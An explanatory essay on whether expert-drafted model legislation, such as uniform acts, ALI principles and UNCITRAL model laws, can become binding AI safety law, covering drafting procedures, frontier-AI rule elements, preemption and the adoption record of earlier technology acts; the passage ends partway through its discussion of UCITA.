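# Expert-drafted model legislation as a route to AI safety rules

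## What model legislation is and who writes it

Model legislation is a complete draft of a law, written by people outside a legislature in the hope that legislatures will pass it. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, has drafted more than 300 such acts since 1892, on subjects including sales, wills, child custody and trade secrets. Other organisations write draft laws for national parliaments or draft treaties for countries to join. The general term for all of these drafts is "model text". An organisation that writes one is a drafting body, and enactment is the passing of the text into law, with or without changes.

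Scholars, campaigners and AI companies now write model legislation for advanced AI. A model text has no legal force until a government adopts it, which can take years or decades, while AI models change within months. Legislatures also alter what they adopt, sometimes removing the provisions that mattered most to the drafters. The drafters seldom hold elected office. The question is whether expert-drafted texts can become binding AI safety law soon enough, in good enough form and with enough public authority.

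### What each kind of text requires of a government

A uniform act is a statute written for every US state to enact in the same words, so that a sale or a custody order keeps its legal effect when the parties cross a state line. The best-known example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, loans secured on goods, and payments. All 50 states have enacted it in whole or in part, but Gary recounts in *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (2018) that they changed enough of the wording to trouble the original drafters.

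A model act leaves each legislature room to cut and adapt the text. The Uniform Law Commission may use this label when an act can achieve most of its purpose without every state adopting all of it. Under the commission's *New Project Criteria*, its executive committee designates an act as uniform if it expects a large number of states to enact it and if uniformity among states is a principal objective; otherwise the act is a model act. The committee normally decides shortly before the text is final, and its prediction can be wrong. For example, the commission approved a Uniform Marital Property Act in 1983, but only Wisconsin enacted it, and the text later became a model act.

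Neither label is legally binding. A state may amend a uniform act the year after enacting it, and the other states have no legal grounds to object. The American Public Human Services Association (APHSA 2024) contrasts this freedom with an interstate compact, a contract whose obligations member states can enforce against one another.

An international model law works for national parliaments much as a model act works for American states. UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, defines it as a suggested pattern for national lawmakers to consider. A parliament passes a model law like any other bill, with whatever changes it likes, and no state signs it. UNCITRAL (2025) lists the states that used its model law on public procurement, but notes that they adopted its provisions to varying extents, to suit their own legal traditions and policies. Adoption is hard to count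 because such a list can include both near copies and loose borrowings.

A draft treaty requires far more of states than a model law does. States must first agree to negotiate, often through a formal decision called a negotiating mandate. They must then agree on a final text, and each state must ratify it, which means accepting it as binding, because signing alone does not do this. Once the treaty is in force, a member state may depart from it only where the treaty allows reservations, which are exceptions a state declares for itself. The state may also have to pass a domestic law to carry out its promises.

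UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts rules of private law, has a test for when to choose a treaty, the harder option, over a model law. According to its *Overview*, model laws and statements of principle are enough where a binding instrument is not essential, but a treaty is generally necessary where the rules affect third parties or the public interest. UNIDROIT had matters such as property law in mind, but the same reasoning would seem to favour treaties for AI accidents that could injure people in countries with no say over the developer.

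### Who writes model texts, and who appoints and pays them

The bodies that write these texts range from public commissions to single companies.

| Kind of body | Example | Who chooses the members or drafters | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official commission | Uniform Law Commission | State governors, in most states | Mainly state governments |
| Professional society | American Law Institute | Members nominate; its council elects | Publishing, courses, dues, gifts, rent |
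| Intergovernmental body | UNCITRAL | UN General Assembly elects 70 member states | United Nations |
| Intergovernmental body | UNIDROIT | Its secretariat picks expert study groups | 65 member states |
| Intergovernmental body | International Law Commission | States nominate, and the General Assembly elects, 34 experts | United Nations |
| Scholarly panel | Harvard Research in International Law (1929–39) | Its private organisers | Private funds |
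| Campaign group | American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | The group itself | Corporate sponsors, among others |
| Company | Anthropic | The company | The company |

The people who appoint a body's members do not always choose who writes the first draft. Uniform law commissioners are unpaid and must be lawyers. The Uniform Law Commission hires a reporter to write successive drafts for a committee of commissioners. The reporter is usually a law professor with expertise in the subject, according to the commission's *Drafting Committees* page. The American Law Institute, a society of judges, lawyers and professors, works similarly and, according to its *Annual Fund* page, pays its professors stipends.

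Appointment by governors is common but not universal. Wisconsin's delegation has eight core members: the heads of two legislative staff agencies or their designees, four legislators divided equally between the parties, and two members of the public picked by the governor. A Wisconsin commissioner is therefore quite likely to be a legislator who will later vote on the commission's drafts, or to work for legislators who will. No government appoints the members of the American Law Institute, although the council that elects them includes sitting judges. According to the institute's *About Our Members*, one member confidentially nominates a candidate, two more write letters of support, and the council or its executive committee elects the candidate. Practising lawyers then pay $475 a year, professors $300 and judges $150.

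The international bodies differ in whom their members represent. UNCITRAL's members are states, elected for six-year terms with regional balance in mind, and their delegates represent governments. The International Law Commission, which drafts texts on public international law (on crimes against humanity, for instance), consists of individuals. States nominate and elect them, but they serve in their own capacity, as Michael Wood, then a member, explains in *Statute of the International Law Commission*. In 2002 the UN General Assembly set their honorarium at one dollar a year. UNIDROIT's study groups also consist of experts who sit as individuals, and governments take over only when a draft treaty reaches negotiation.

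Funding can influence which subjects a drafting body takes on, even when it doesn't affect the wording. The American Law Institute uses gifts to pay for work on subjects such as policing, because books on those subjects may not earn back their costs. In the institute's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), its departing president said the difficulties of his nine years in office included financial pressure from changes in legal publishing and attempts by unnamed outside groups to influence or undermine the institute's process.

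Private groups can draft model laws without being appointed by anyone. Wood counts the Harvard project among the "private ventures" that tried to codify international law before the United Nations existed. ALEC brings together state legislators and companies, and the encyclopedia article *Model law* classes it with other corporate-sponsored organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators. The framework is a borderline case because it lists what a law should require but leaves most of the statutory drafting to others. A law based on it would also apply to Anthropic itself.

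### Documents that resemble model texts

An expert report gives reasons and recommendations but leaves the drafting to someone else. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he commissioned a report from a group of academics. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. A legislator who agreed with all of it would still have had to decide which companies to cover, how many days to allow for reporting and what fine to impose, all of which a model statute specifies.

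Law-drafting bodies also produce documents that are not written as statutes. The American Law Institute (2025) writes its model codes, such as the Model Penal Code, in statutory language for legislatures to enact. Its Restatements set out existing law, mainly for courts, and its Principles often take the form of best practices for legislatures, agencies or private organisations. The institute's current project on civil liability for AI belongs to the Principles, so the finished text will not be a bill that a state can pass as written.

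A technical standard specifies how to build, test or manage something, and engineers can follow it even if no law requires them to. It gains legal force when a statute or regulation names it, which is called incorporation by reference. This lets a legislature adopt the standard's content without reprinting it or, sometimes, even debating it.

Voluntary commitments are promises by companies, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the most recent American example, President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord's terms include independent audits and protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala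 noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

These kinds of documents overlap. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is voluntary, but it exists to spell out duties that a binding law, the EU AI Act, states only broadly. Promises can also become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that matched what the industry already did.

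### What AI safety rules try to do

The rules at issue address a few severe risks from frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Legislators worry that such a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that it could carry out a cyberattack or another serious crime with little human involvement, or that its developer could lose control of it. American bills call these dangers catastrophic risks and usually define them by the size of the harm, commonly more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

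A law needs a test for which AI models it covers, and most use a FLOP threshold. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication, and the law covers models whose training takes more than a set number of them. The usual American figure is 10^26. At roughly 10^15 operations a second, one advanced AI chip would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, while 30,000 in constant use would need less than six weeks.

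The test is attractive because a developer can calculate the number before anyone knows what the model can do. But the number is only a proxy for danger. Newsom made this objection in his 2024 veto, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones. The choice of threshold also greatly affects how many models are covered. The EU applies its stricter duties from 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. Among the models that the research group Epoch AI tracked in May 2026, CSIS counted three above 10^26 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below its threshold, which partly answers Newsom's objection.

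A developer whose model falls within the law must usually write a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what level of risk it will accept, what it does to reduce the risk and how it protects the model from theft. The developer must publish the framework, often with commercially sensitive parts blacked out, and keep it up to date. Developers choose much of the content themselves, which helps explain why companies have found the duty tolerable.

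Authorities use incident reports to learn what has gone wrong. A typical American rule allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU code sets more deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for certain other harms.

In a third-party audit, outsiders check either the model or whether the company follows its own framework. This is the most contested item of the set. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired a working group on the European code, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry has resisted audits with mixed success. Illinois made them compulsory, while California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used one.

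### Preemption

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, threatens any model legislation written for American states. The founders of the Uniform Law Commission feared that inconsistent state laws would lead Congress to impose a national rule, and hoped to prevent this by getting the states to agree among themselves. The commission still considers whether a proposed project could help avoid preemption. The threat to state AI laws is immediate. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them and dropped it. That December an executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House, which considers some of them cumbersome, recommended that Congress preempt those. An executive order cannot ordinarily override a state statute by itself, but an act of Congress can, and it could make a model act unenforceable in every state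 that had passed it. Congress could also copy the model act into federal law, and CSIS urges it to base a federal law on what the states have already tried.

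## How a professional body drafts a model statute

The Uniform Law Commission takes at least three years to produce an act, with one year spent studying the subject and two spent drafting. Its current revision of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a fairly ordinary project. The original act, which protects confidential business information, dates from 1979, and 52 jurisdictions have adopted it. The commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025) reports that its executive committee appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 to update the act's text and official comments.

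### From proposal to vote

A project starts as a proposal from a commissioner or an outside body such as a bar association, government agency or industry group. The commission's Committee on Scope and Program invites proposals twice a year. It may pass a proposal to a study committee, which researches the subject and advises whether to draft anything. Study committees seldom meet in person, but according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees*, they hold meetings with interested groups where that would help gauge the need for an act and the likely support for it. Opponents can therefore stop a project before any of it is written. After the study, the executive committee decides whether drafting should begin. The commission generally avoids politically controversial subjects.

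The drafting committee consists of a chair, several commissioners from different states, and the reporter, who writes the text. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, assigns an adviser, and its specialist sections often send others. Interest groups send representatives, known as observers. Anyone may attend the meetings and join the discussion, and the Uniform Law Commission posts all drafts on its website. The committee holds two working meetings a year, each usually over a long weekend, and presents its draft at the commission's annual meeting in July. Over the two-year minimum, this amounts to two presentations and four working meetings, which total roughly twelve days.

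The commissioners are all lawyers, so technical knowledge comes in mainly at the working meetings, where outsiders can speak. An engineer who knows how a regulated product works will normally attend as an observer, who can argue but has no vote at the annual meeting. This would matter a good deal for an act specifying which tests an AI developer must run, though it hardly matters for a statute on wills, where lawyers are the experts.

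Drafting committees also learn from states that have already legislated. In 2016 the commission approved an act limiting employers' access to their workers' social media accounts, after its committee studied Michigan's statute and several others. Gary recounts that Wisconsin had already passed its own law, modelled on Michigan's, in the 2013 session.

Before the annual meeting, a Committee on Style checks the draft's wording without altering its meaning. At the meeting, more than 300 commissioners go through the draft line by line, questioning the drafting committee and proposing amendments. The committee normally spends the next year on revisions and brings the act back the following July. At this second reading, a majority of those voting can amend the text. Acts often change significantly during these debates. The trade secrets committee, appointed in July 2025, could not normally have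 presented a first reading before July 2026, so July 2027 is the earliest likely date for its second reading and final vote.

In the final vote, each state delegation has one vote, which it cannot cast if its members split evenly. Approval requires a majority of the delegations present and at least 20 votes. The District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands also send delegations, making 53 in all, so an act needs 27 votes if all attend. Few acts reach this vote each year. The commission approved three in 2025, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025), and four in 2026, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*. It approved 27 in the four years to 2018.

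The commission then usually asks the ABA's House of Delegates to approve the act too. A refusal does not invalidate the act, but state legislators may take notice, and the commission has rewritten acts to get the ABA's approval. The delegates rejected the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act in 1971 but accepted an amended version in 1974. They rejected the Collaborative Law Act in 2010 and again, after amendments, in 2011.

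Each commissioner then has a duty to seek the introduction and enactment of the commission's acts in his or her own state, unless the state's commissioners consider an act inappropriate there. Staff in Chicago supply testimony and keep a tally of enactments, which requires them to judge whether a state's version is close enough to the commission's text to count. Wisconsin's delegation first sends a new act to specialist sections of the state bar and usually waits for their comments. By tradition, the delegation does not promote acts that look politically controversial or that would cost the state significant money without a new source of funds. It might therefore not promote an AI safety act that needed a new state office to enforce it, even if the act had won the national vote.

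### The American Law Institute and UNCITRAL

The American Law Institute also relies on reporters, but different groups review their drafts. Advisers chosen for the project comment on a Preliminary Draft, as does a consultative group that any member of the institute may join. The group's volunteers need not know the subject; according to The ALI Adviser's *How ALI Works*, they are valuable because they read a draft as its intended audience would. The reporters then prepare a Council Draft for the institute's governing council and, if the council approves, a Tentative Draft for the members to vote on at their annual meeting in May. Both the council and the members must approve a text before it represents the institute's position.

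Outsiders see much less of the American Law Institute's drafting than of the Uniform Law Commission's. The institute's *Project Life Cycle* restricts Preliminary and Council Drafts to project participants and the council, and the public gets a Tentative Draft only after the annual meeting. Lawyers and judges can cite the Tentative Draft once the members have approved it.

A large project goes through the sequence many times, a few chapters at a time, over a period of years. The reporters on liability insurance produced their first Preliminary Draft in 2011 and brought a final draft to the members in 2018, according to The ALI Adviser. Work on a volume on remedies in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, ran from 2019 to 2026, according to the institute's summer newsletter, which opens with its president's letter, *Strengthening the Institutions We Share* (Jefferson, 2026).

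The members sometimes refuse a text. In May 2026 they approved a set of sections on corporate governance but sent one back for revision. Specialists on a project cannot block a text. More than a third of the participants in the institute's copyright project resigned in May 2025 and asked for their names to be removed, as the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026) noted in a letter to the institute. The institute still approved the final sections.

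UNCITRAL works through government delegations. Its secretariat prepares drafts, often with help from outside experts, and a working group of member states reviews them in sessions of about a week, once or twice a year. Other states, international organisations and professional associations attend as observers and may speak. The full commission then adopts the text at its annual session by consensus, meaning that the chair looks for wording to which no delegation maintains a formal objection. Delegations can therefore block or weaken a provision that most others support. But governments have helped draft the final text, which American state legislatures do not do for uniform acts.

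| | Uniform Law Commission | American Law Institute | UNCITRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the drafts | Reporter | Reporters | Secretariat |
| Main entry point for technical knowledge | Observers at drafting meetings | Advisers at project meetings | Outside experts, delegates and observers |
| Can stop a text | Executive committee, commissioners or state delegations | Council or members | Member states that withhold consensus |
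| Final approval | Majority of delegations present, at least 20 | Council, then members | Consensus of member states |

### Why people draft laws they cannot sell

The Uniform Law Commission's commissioners are unpaid and must ask their states to cover their expenses at the annual meeting. *Law as a Byproduct* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 2011) offers an economic explanation of why people do this work.

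Elected legislators have weak incentives to devise new statutes. A legislator who devises a good one gains little from it, because other states can copy it freely, and takes the blame if it fails. A private drafter might do better if he could sell his text, as software companies sell programs. But American courts have held that an author loses ownership of a text once a legislature enacts it, since people must be free to read and use the rules that bind them. The drafter can keep ownership only if the text is not enacted, in which case no court is bound to apply it.

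Their model shows why enactment is worth so much. Each business has an ideal set of legal rules, a point *x* between 0 and 1. A statute at *s* costs the business τ(*s* − *x*)², so the cost grows with the square of the distance between the two, scaled by τ. An existing, unsuitable statute costs every business *M*τ, with *M* greater than 1. A business could instead use a privately written text at *a*, but courts will enforce it only with probability φ, and if they refuse, the business pays a larger sum, *R*τ, to reorganise. Its expected cost is then φτ(*a* − *x*)² + (1 − φ)*R*τ.

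Even if the private text fits perfectly, so that *a* equals *x*, the business will still prefer the old statute whenever (1 − φ)*R* exceeds *M*. For example, if *M* is 1.1 and *R* is 2, the chance of enforcement, φ, must be more than 45 per cent before the business will prefer the private text. Enactment raises φ to 1, which removes this problem but also ends the drafter's ownership of the text.

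Kobayashi and Ribstein argue that people therefore draft laws as a by-product of other work that does reward them. Lawyers gain a reputation for expertise and can write the treatises and forms that a new statute calls for. Interest groups offer legislators a finished bill because it helps them lobby. In Kobayashi and Ribstein's account, the Uniform Law Commission drafts laws because its members want uniformity, which protects states from competing over the quality of their laws.

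These motives affect the statute's contents. If businesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a statute at the midpoint imposes a total cost of τ/12. If the drafters' other interests move it to one quarter, the cost rises to 7τ/48, 75 per cent more. Kobayashi and Ribstein suspect that lawyers favour complexity, since vague and complicated statutes create legal work. They also think that many members of drafting committees do the work on behalf of interest groups, a form of lobbying that Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott have modelled separately.

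The claim about ownership needs some qualification. The Uniform Law Commission earns money from publishers who use its copyrighted material, and has earned it from the Uniform Commercial Code for decades. But state legislatures still provide most of its budget, so sales cannot be the main reason for the work. The model also measures only how well a law suits the businesses that use it. A safety statute is largely meant to benefit other people, and a text that suited every AI developer perfectly might protect the public badly.

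The by-product argument still fits the institute's AI project fairly well. Its chief reporter, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, told an interviewer in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) that the project was "a great platform" for the questions he wanted to work on. He has also published a new edition of his casebook, now titled *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, which The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists as a related publication. Subjects therefore attract drafters partly because of the later work that lawyers and professors can base on them, though none of this suggests bad faith.

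### What these bodies are doing about AI

The Uniform Law Commission announced a study committee on the use of AI by state governments in September 2023. According to the charge reproduced by CDIA, a trade association of consumer data companies, the committee was to consider an act on how states buy AI tools, audit them, guard against bias and give people a way to appeal. The commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI*, a memorandum the committee received in April 2024, covered procurement, procedural safeguards and uses such as policing and schools. One New York bill then pending would have barred state agencies from buying any AI that a law had not specifically authorised. The survey did not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk.

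In April 2026 the commission still listed the project as a study. It had spent more than two and a half years on a stage that can take one year, and in that time California and New York had both passed frontier AI laws. In May 2026 the commission had no drafting committee on AI in state government, so there was no draft act. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists seven new committees, none of them on AI. The two drafting committees among them were to cover fraudulent property deeds and the custody of pets after divorce. A separate committee on pornographic deepfakes was inactive.

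The American Law Institute has got further with a project on a different subject, which sets out principles for deciding who must pay when an AI system injures someone or damages property. The idea grew out of a conference that the Carnegie Foundation and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, held in Palo Alto after the release of ChatGPT. They feared that AI companies were neglecting safety while they waited for Congress to regulate. Geistfeld and other tort lawyers told the companies that existing law made them liable for harm. Some attendees wanted to know more exactly what that law required of them, and Geistfeld wrote the project proposal with people from Carnegie and the industry. The institute's council approved it in October 2024.

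About 60 advisers comment on the drafts. According to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, participants in the project include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as judges, professors, practising lawyers and civil-society groups. AI companies can therefore supply technical knowledge at the earliest stage of drafting, when the text is easiest to change and the public cannot read it.

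Participants discussed Preliminary Draft No. 2 on 26 June 2026. Its five opening sections are almost entirely new and apply the project to AI models and systems rather than to computer algorithms in general. Three more sections deal with whether AI is a product or a service. A seller can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, whereas someone injured by a service must usually prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Courts used to settle the question by asking whether the thing was tangible. In Geistfeld's view, they did so because a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into a physical object, so a court can judge the object without examining the manufacturer's conduct. An AI model is intangible, but its developer's safety decisions are built into it in much the same way. However, its output is information, which courts have often treated as a service.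 The advisers were lukewarm about the reporters' first attempt to separate products from services, and the reporters rewrote it.

The reporters also have to divide responsibility among companies. Geistfeld described AI systems as layers, with other firms' products built on top of a base model. Only the base model's developer controls its original training data, so the developer must bear the duty for that data. The company that offers the finished service to customers may instead be responsible for monitoring misuse. The reporters have deferred the liability of users to a second phase. They have not yet worked through causation, which Geistfeld expects to be among the hardest subjects. He pointed out that the developer's duty of care would be meaningless if victims could never prove that an AI system caused their injury.

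The American Law Institute's members did not vote on any of this at their May 2026 meeting. The institute scheduled another meeting of advisers for 30 October, on a further Preliminary Draft. The next annual meeting is in May 2027, and no part of the text can become the institute's official position before then.

Neither body has a project devoted to catastrophic risk from frontier models. The American Law Institute's project comes closer because its scope is physical harm. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets no upper limit on that harm, and Geistfeld gave filters against requests for bioweapon instructions as an example of a precaution that a developer should foresee. In principle, the same rules would apply to a mass-casualty attack. But liability lawsuits come after people have been hurt. Fear of being sued may make a developer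 more careful, yet the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. The project also does not set up the safety frameworks, incident reports or audits that frontier AI statutes use to catch problems earlier.

Campaigners have moved faster on the same legal question. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, proposed a model state bill that declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be the manufacturers, with an exception for certain changes made by others. The bill also bars developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted on its own. A legislature could pass this without a theory of when information counts as a product, although courts might then have to work one out case by case.

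The institute's principles could also end up in a statute. A new Uniform Law Commission study committee on government ethics may base an act on principles the institute has already finished, and a later committee could do the same for AI liability. Geistfeld hopes to influence courts with early drafts but expects the complete volume to take "easily a decade". The project was approved in 2024 and the commission would need at least three more years, so a uniform act that waited for the complete volume would reach state legislatures in about 2037.

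## Why legislatures adopt some model statutes and ignore others

After the Uniform Law Commission approves an act, each state decides whether to pass it, and many acts pass in few states or none. Wisconsin passed 145 uniform or model acts, or amendments to them, between 1893 and 2018, according to Gary, while the commission approved more than 300. Kansas has over 40 uniform laws in its statutes, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Uniform Laws in Kansas* (2026). Part of the gap between approvals and adoptions is harmless, because new acts replace old ones. But adoption also varies widely from act to act. Every state has passed some version of the commission's act on interstate child support, while no state ever passed its Uniform Statute of Limitations Act of 1937.

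### Evidence that states choose selectively

Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) published the first economic study of this pattern, *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, which compared uniform acts' success in state legislatures with a cost-benefit analysis of uniformity. They found that states tend to adopt the proposals for which the benefits of uniformity outweigh the drawbacks. They also found that the Uniform Law Commission issues many proposals that fail this test, and that its influence gets some of them enacted anyway.

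Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999), in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, describe the benefits and drawbacks of uniform state laws. If states share a rule, businesses need not learn 50 versions of it or guess which version a court will apply. Part-time legislators get a text drafted by experts. A court ruling in one state helps judges elsewhere interpret the same words, and Congress has less reason to step in. The main drawback is that states stop experimenting and give up rules that suit local conditions. Uniform laws also become outdated, because the commission must decide to revise an act and the states must then debate it again. Kobayashi and Ribstein thought this problem especially serious for fast-moving technology. They rated the Uniform Commercial Code among the more efficient uniform laws, since it covers routine deals that people want to close without researching the law.

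States passed revisions of the code almost as a formality, they wrote, but acts the commission drafted without the American Law Institute were not, on average, widely adopted. They suggested three ways the commission's backing can still get a poor proposal enacted. An interest group can present a bill that favours it as the work of a respected and apparently neutral body. The commission's text can become a focal point, the version each state picks because it expects the others to pick it. And the groups that advised on the draft can lobby their own legislators for it.

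The sorting result depends on Ribstein and Kobayashi's judgement of which subjects need uniform law. They also treated greater freedom of contract as efficient, as Carney (2014) points out in *Larry Ribstein's Federalism Scholarship and the Unfinished Agenda*. Carney adds that most people would accept competition as wholly good only where it doesn't affect third parties. Safety statutes exist because of effects on third parties. The study is therefore good evidence that legislatures respond to a business need for common rules, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise a good safety law.

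### How far enacted texts stay uniform

Ribstein and Kobayashi also studied how states converged without a uniform act to copy. A limited liability company protects its owners from the firm's debts but can be taxed as a partnership. Wyoming invented the form in 1977 and Florida copied it in 1982. Other states followed after the Internal Revenue Service ruled favourably on its tax treatment in 1988. Some, including Wisconsin, legislated before the commission had approved a uniform act. In *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, Kobayashi and Ribstein (1995) found that the statutes had become significantly alike where uniformity was useful, and that herd behaviour did not explain this. For provisions on tax and on dealings with outsiders, the adoption rate was 62 per cent.

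Kobayashi and Ribstein concluded that the commission's Uniform Limited Liability Company Act was undermining uniformity. A prototype statute from the American Bar Association had more influence on what states enacted. Carney, who worked on Georgia's statute, says his committee took its guidance from the prototype and from other Georgia laws.

He offers a more mundane explanation for the convergence, however. To be taxed as a partnership, an LLC could have no more than two of four characteristics that the tax authorities associated with corporations. Each legislature may have drafted its statute to meet that test, without considering what other states had done. Carney also asks why any state would adopt the uniform act's inefficient provisions if states tend towards efficient law on their own. So the convergence is well established, but a shared federal constraint may have caused it.

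States seldom enact the commission's text unchanged. In Wisconsin, according to Gary, committees of the state bar ask for changes before a bill is introduced, and legislators add more, often to keep an exception that local lawyers are used to. Occasionally the changes are so extensive that the result no longer counts as the uniform act. By 2018, every state but one had passed the commission's 1997 act on child custody disputes, some with significant modifications. When the commission revises an act, state laws can diverge further, because for a time some states have the new text and others the old.

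### What a state gains by adopting and loses by refusing

The Uniform Commercial Code shows that the appeal of a shared rule can be strong but slow to take effect. Only 34 states had adopted an earlier model statute, the Uniform Sales Act of 1906, by 1947, as Smythe notes in *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States but Not Others?* In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges must follow state court decisions on matters of state law, which ended their practice of applying their own common commercial law. Merchants in New York wanted Congress to fill the gap with a federal sales statute. *Strengthening Federalism* (Stein 2015) recounts how the commission's president, William Schnader, persuaded his colleagues to pursue a state code instead.

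Pennsylvania enacted the Uniform Commercial Code in 1953. It was the home state of William Schnader, who had proposed the code. Progress then stalled, because a common sales law is of little use to a state unless its trading partners have it too, and many states were waiting for New York, the largest commercial centre. New York's law revision commission studied the code for years and recommended changes to it. The state's legislature enacted the code in 1962, which gave the remaining states a reason to join, and by 1968 it was law in 49 states.

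A legislature may adopt a model statute because refusing would cost the state federal money, as happened with the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act. The act lets a parent in one state collect child support from a parent who has moved to another. Congress's 1996 welfare reform law required states to enact it by January 1998 to receive federal funding for child support enforcement. In 2014 Congress attached the same condition to a later version of the act. A committee of the Idaho House rejected that version in April 2015, partly because some members feared it would oblige Idaho to enforce the judgments of foreign religious courts. Facing the loss of its federal money, the legislature passed the act in a special session the next month.

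But federal money explains only part of the act's success. The commission issued its first act on the subject in 1950, and Gary records that every state had passed it or something very similar by 1957, long before Congress imposed the funding condition. A state needs another state's help to collect from an absent parent who lives there, so each had a direct interest in the others joining. The funding condition set a deadline and made states adopt new versions promptly, which they otherwise tend not to do.

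Insurance regulators use a third incentive, accreditation. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of the states' chief insurance regulators, writes model laws and accredits state insurance departments. Accreditation depends partly on whether a state has enacted laws substantially similar to certain models. Other states' regulators rely on an accredited department's examinations of the insurers based in its state. If a state lost accreditation, its insurers could face separate examinations in the other states where they sell policies. Insurers therefore have a reason to lobby for enactment, even of rules they would not have chosen.

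Only some of the NAIC's models count towards accreditation. *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026) maps state action on the NAIC's model law on insurers' data security. The association cautions that a state's place on the map reflects action on the topic, and that the state's law may lack elements of the model or fail to meet accreditation standards. The Uniform Law Commission counts only texts close to its own, so the two bodies' adoption counts are not comparable.

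### Six attempts to legislate for technology

The commission's technology acts are a better guide for AI legislation than the older successes because they dealt with new products and with companies that had their own lobbyists.

| Text | Approved | States that enacted it | Organised opposition | Rival state laws at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Transactions Act | 1999 | 49 | Little | In some states |
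| Computer Information Transactions Act | 1999 | 2 | Consumer groups, libraries, media companies | Almost none |
| Digital assets act, first version | 2014 | Delaware only, in similar form | Technology companies, privacy groups | In a few states |
| Digital assets act, revised | 2015 | 46 by early 2022 | Little | In a few states |
| Automated vehicles act | 2019 | None known | Little | In many states |
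| Personal data act | 2021 | None | Privacy groups | California, Virginia, Colorado |

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract or signature merely because it is electronic. California was the first state to enact it, in 1999. By 2001, 23 states had enacted all or part of it, according to the American Corporate Counsel Association (2001). Illinois became the 49th state to do so in June 2021, leaving New York as the only state that had not adopted it (DLA Piper, *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption*, 2021).

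The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which Congress passed in 2000, encouraged states to adopt the commission's official 1999 text. It lays down the same basic rule for the whole country and overrides conflicting state laws, but makes an exception for states that enact the official text. It also spares state laws that set alternative procedures consistent with the federal ones. A legislature that wanted its own statute to govern without dispute could pass the official text unchanged. E-SIGN rewarded uniform wording as well as enactment, more directly than any other incentive described here.

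The exception cannot have been decisive everywhere. California adopted the uniform act before E-SIGN existed. New York signed its own electronic signature law in September 1999, as Thelen Reid's *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law* noted at the time, and still saw no need for the uniform act more than twenty years later. Illinois also had an older statute and kept it until 2021. States with a law that works tolerably well have no urgent reason to replace it with a better-coordinated one.

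The commission approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) the same year. It covered contracts for software and online information, and its most disputed provisions concerned "shrinkwrap" licences, whose terms the customer sees only after paying and opening the box. Under the act, opening the package or starting to use the software could count as agreement if the customer had a chance to read the terms and return the product for a refund.

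The commission and the American Law Institute began drafting UCITA as a new part of the Uniform Commercial Code. Consumer advocates, librarians and the Federal Trade Commission criticised the drafts. So did trade associations for film studios, record companies, newspapers and broadcasters, and a society of corporate information managers whose members bought software in bulk. In April 1999 the two drafting bodies gave up on adding the text to the code. The commission approved it without the institute that July.

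Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA in 2000, and no other state did. A software company could still bring UCITA to customers in states that had rejected it by writing into its licences that Virginia law applied. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws protecting their residents from such clauses.

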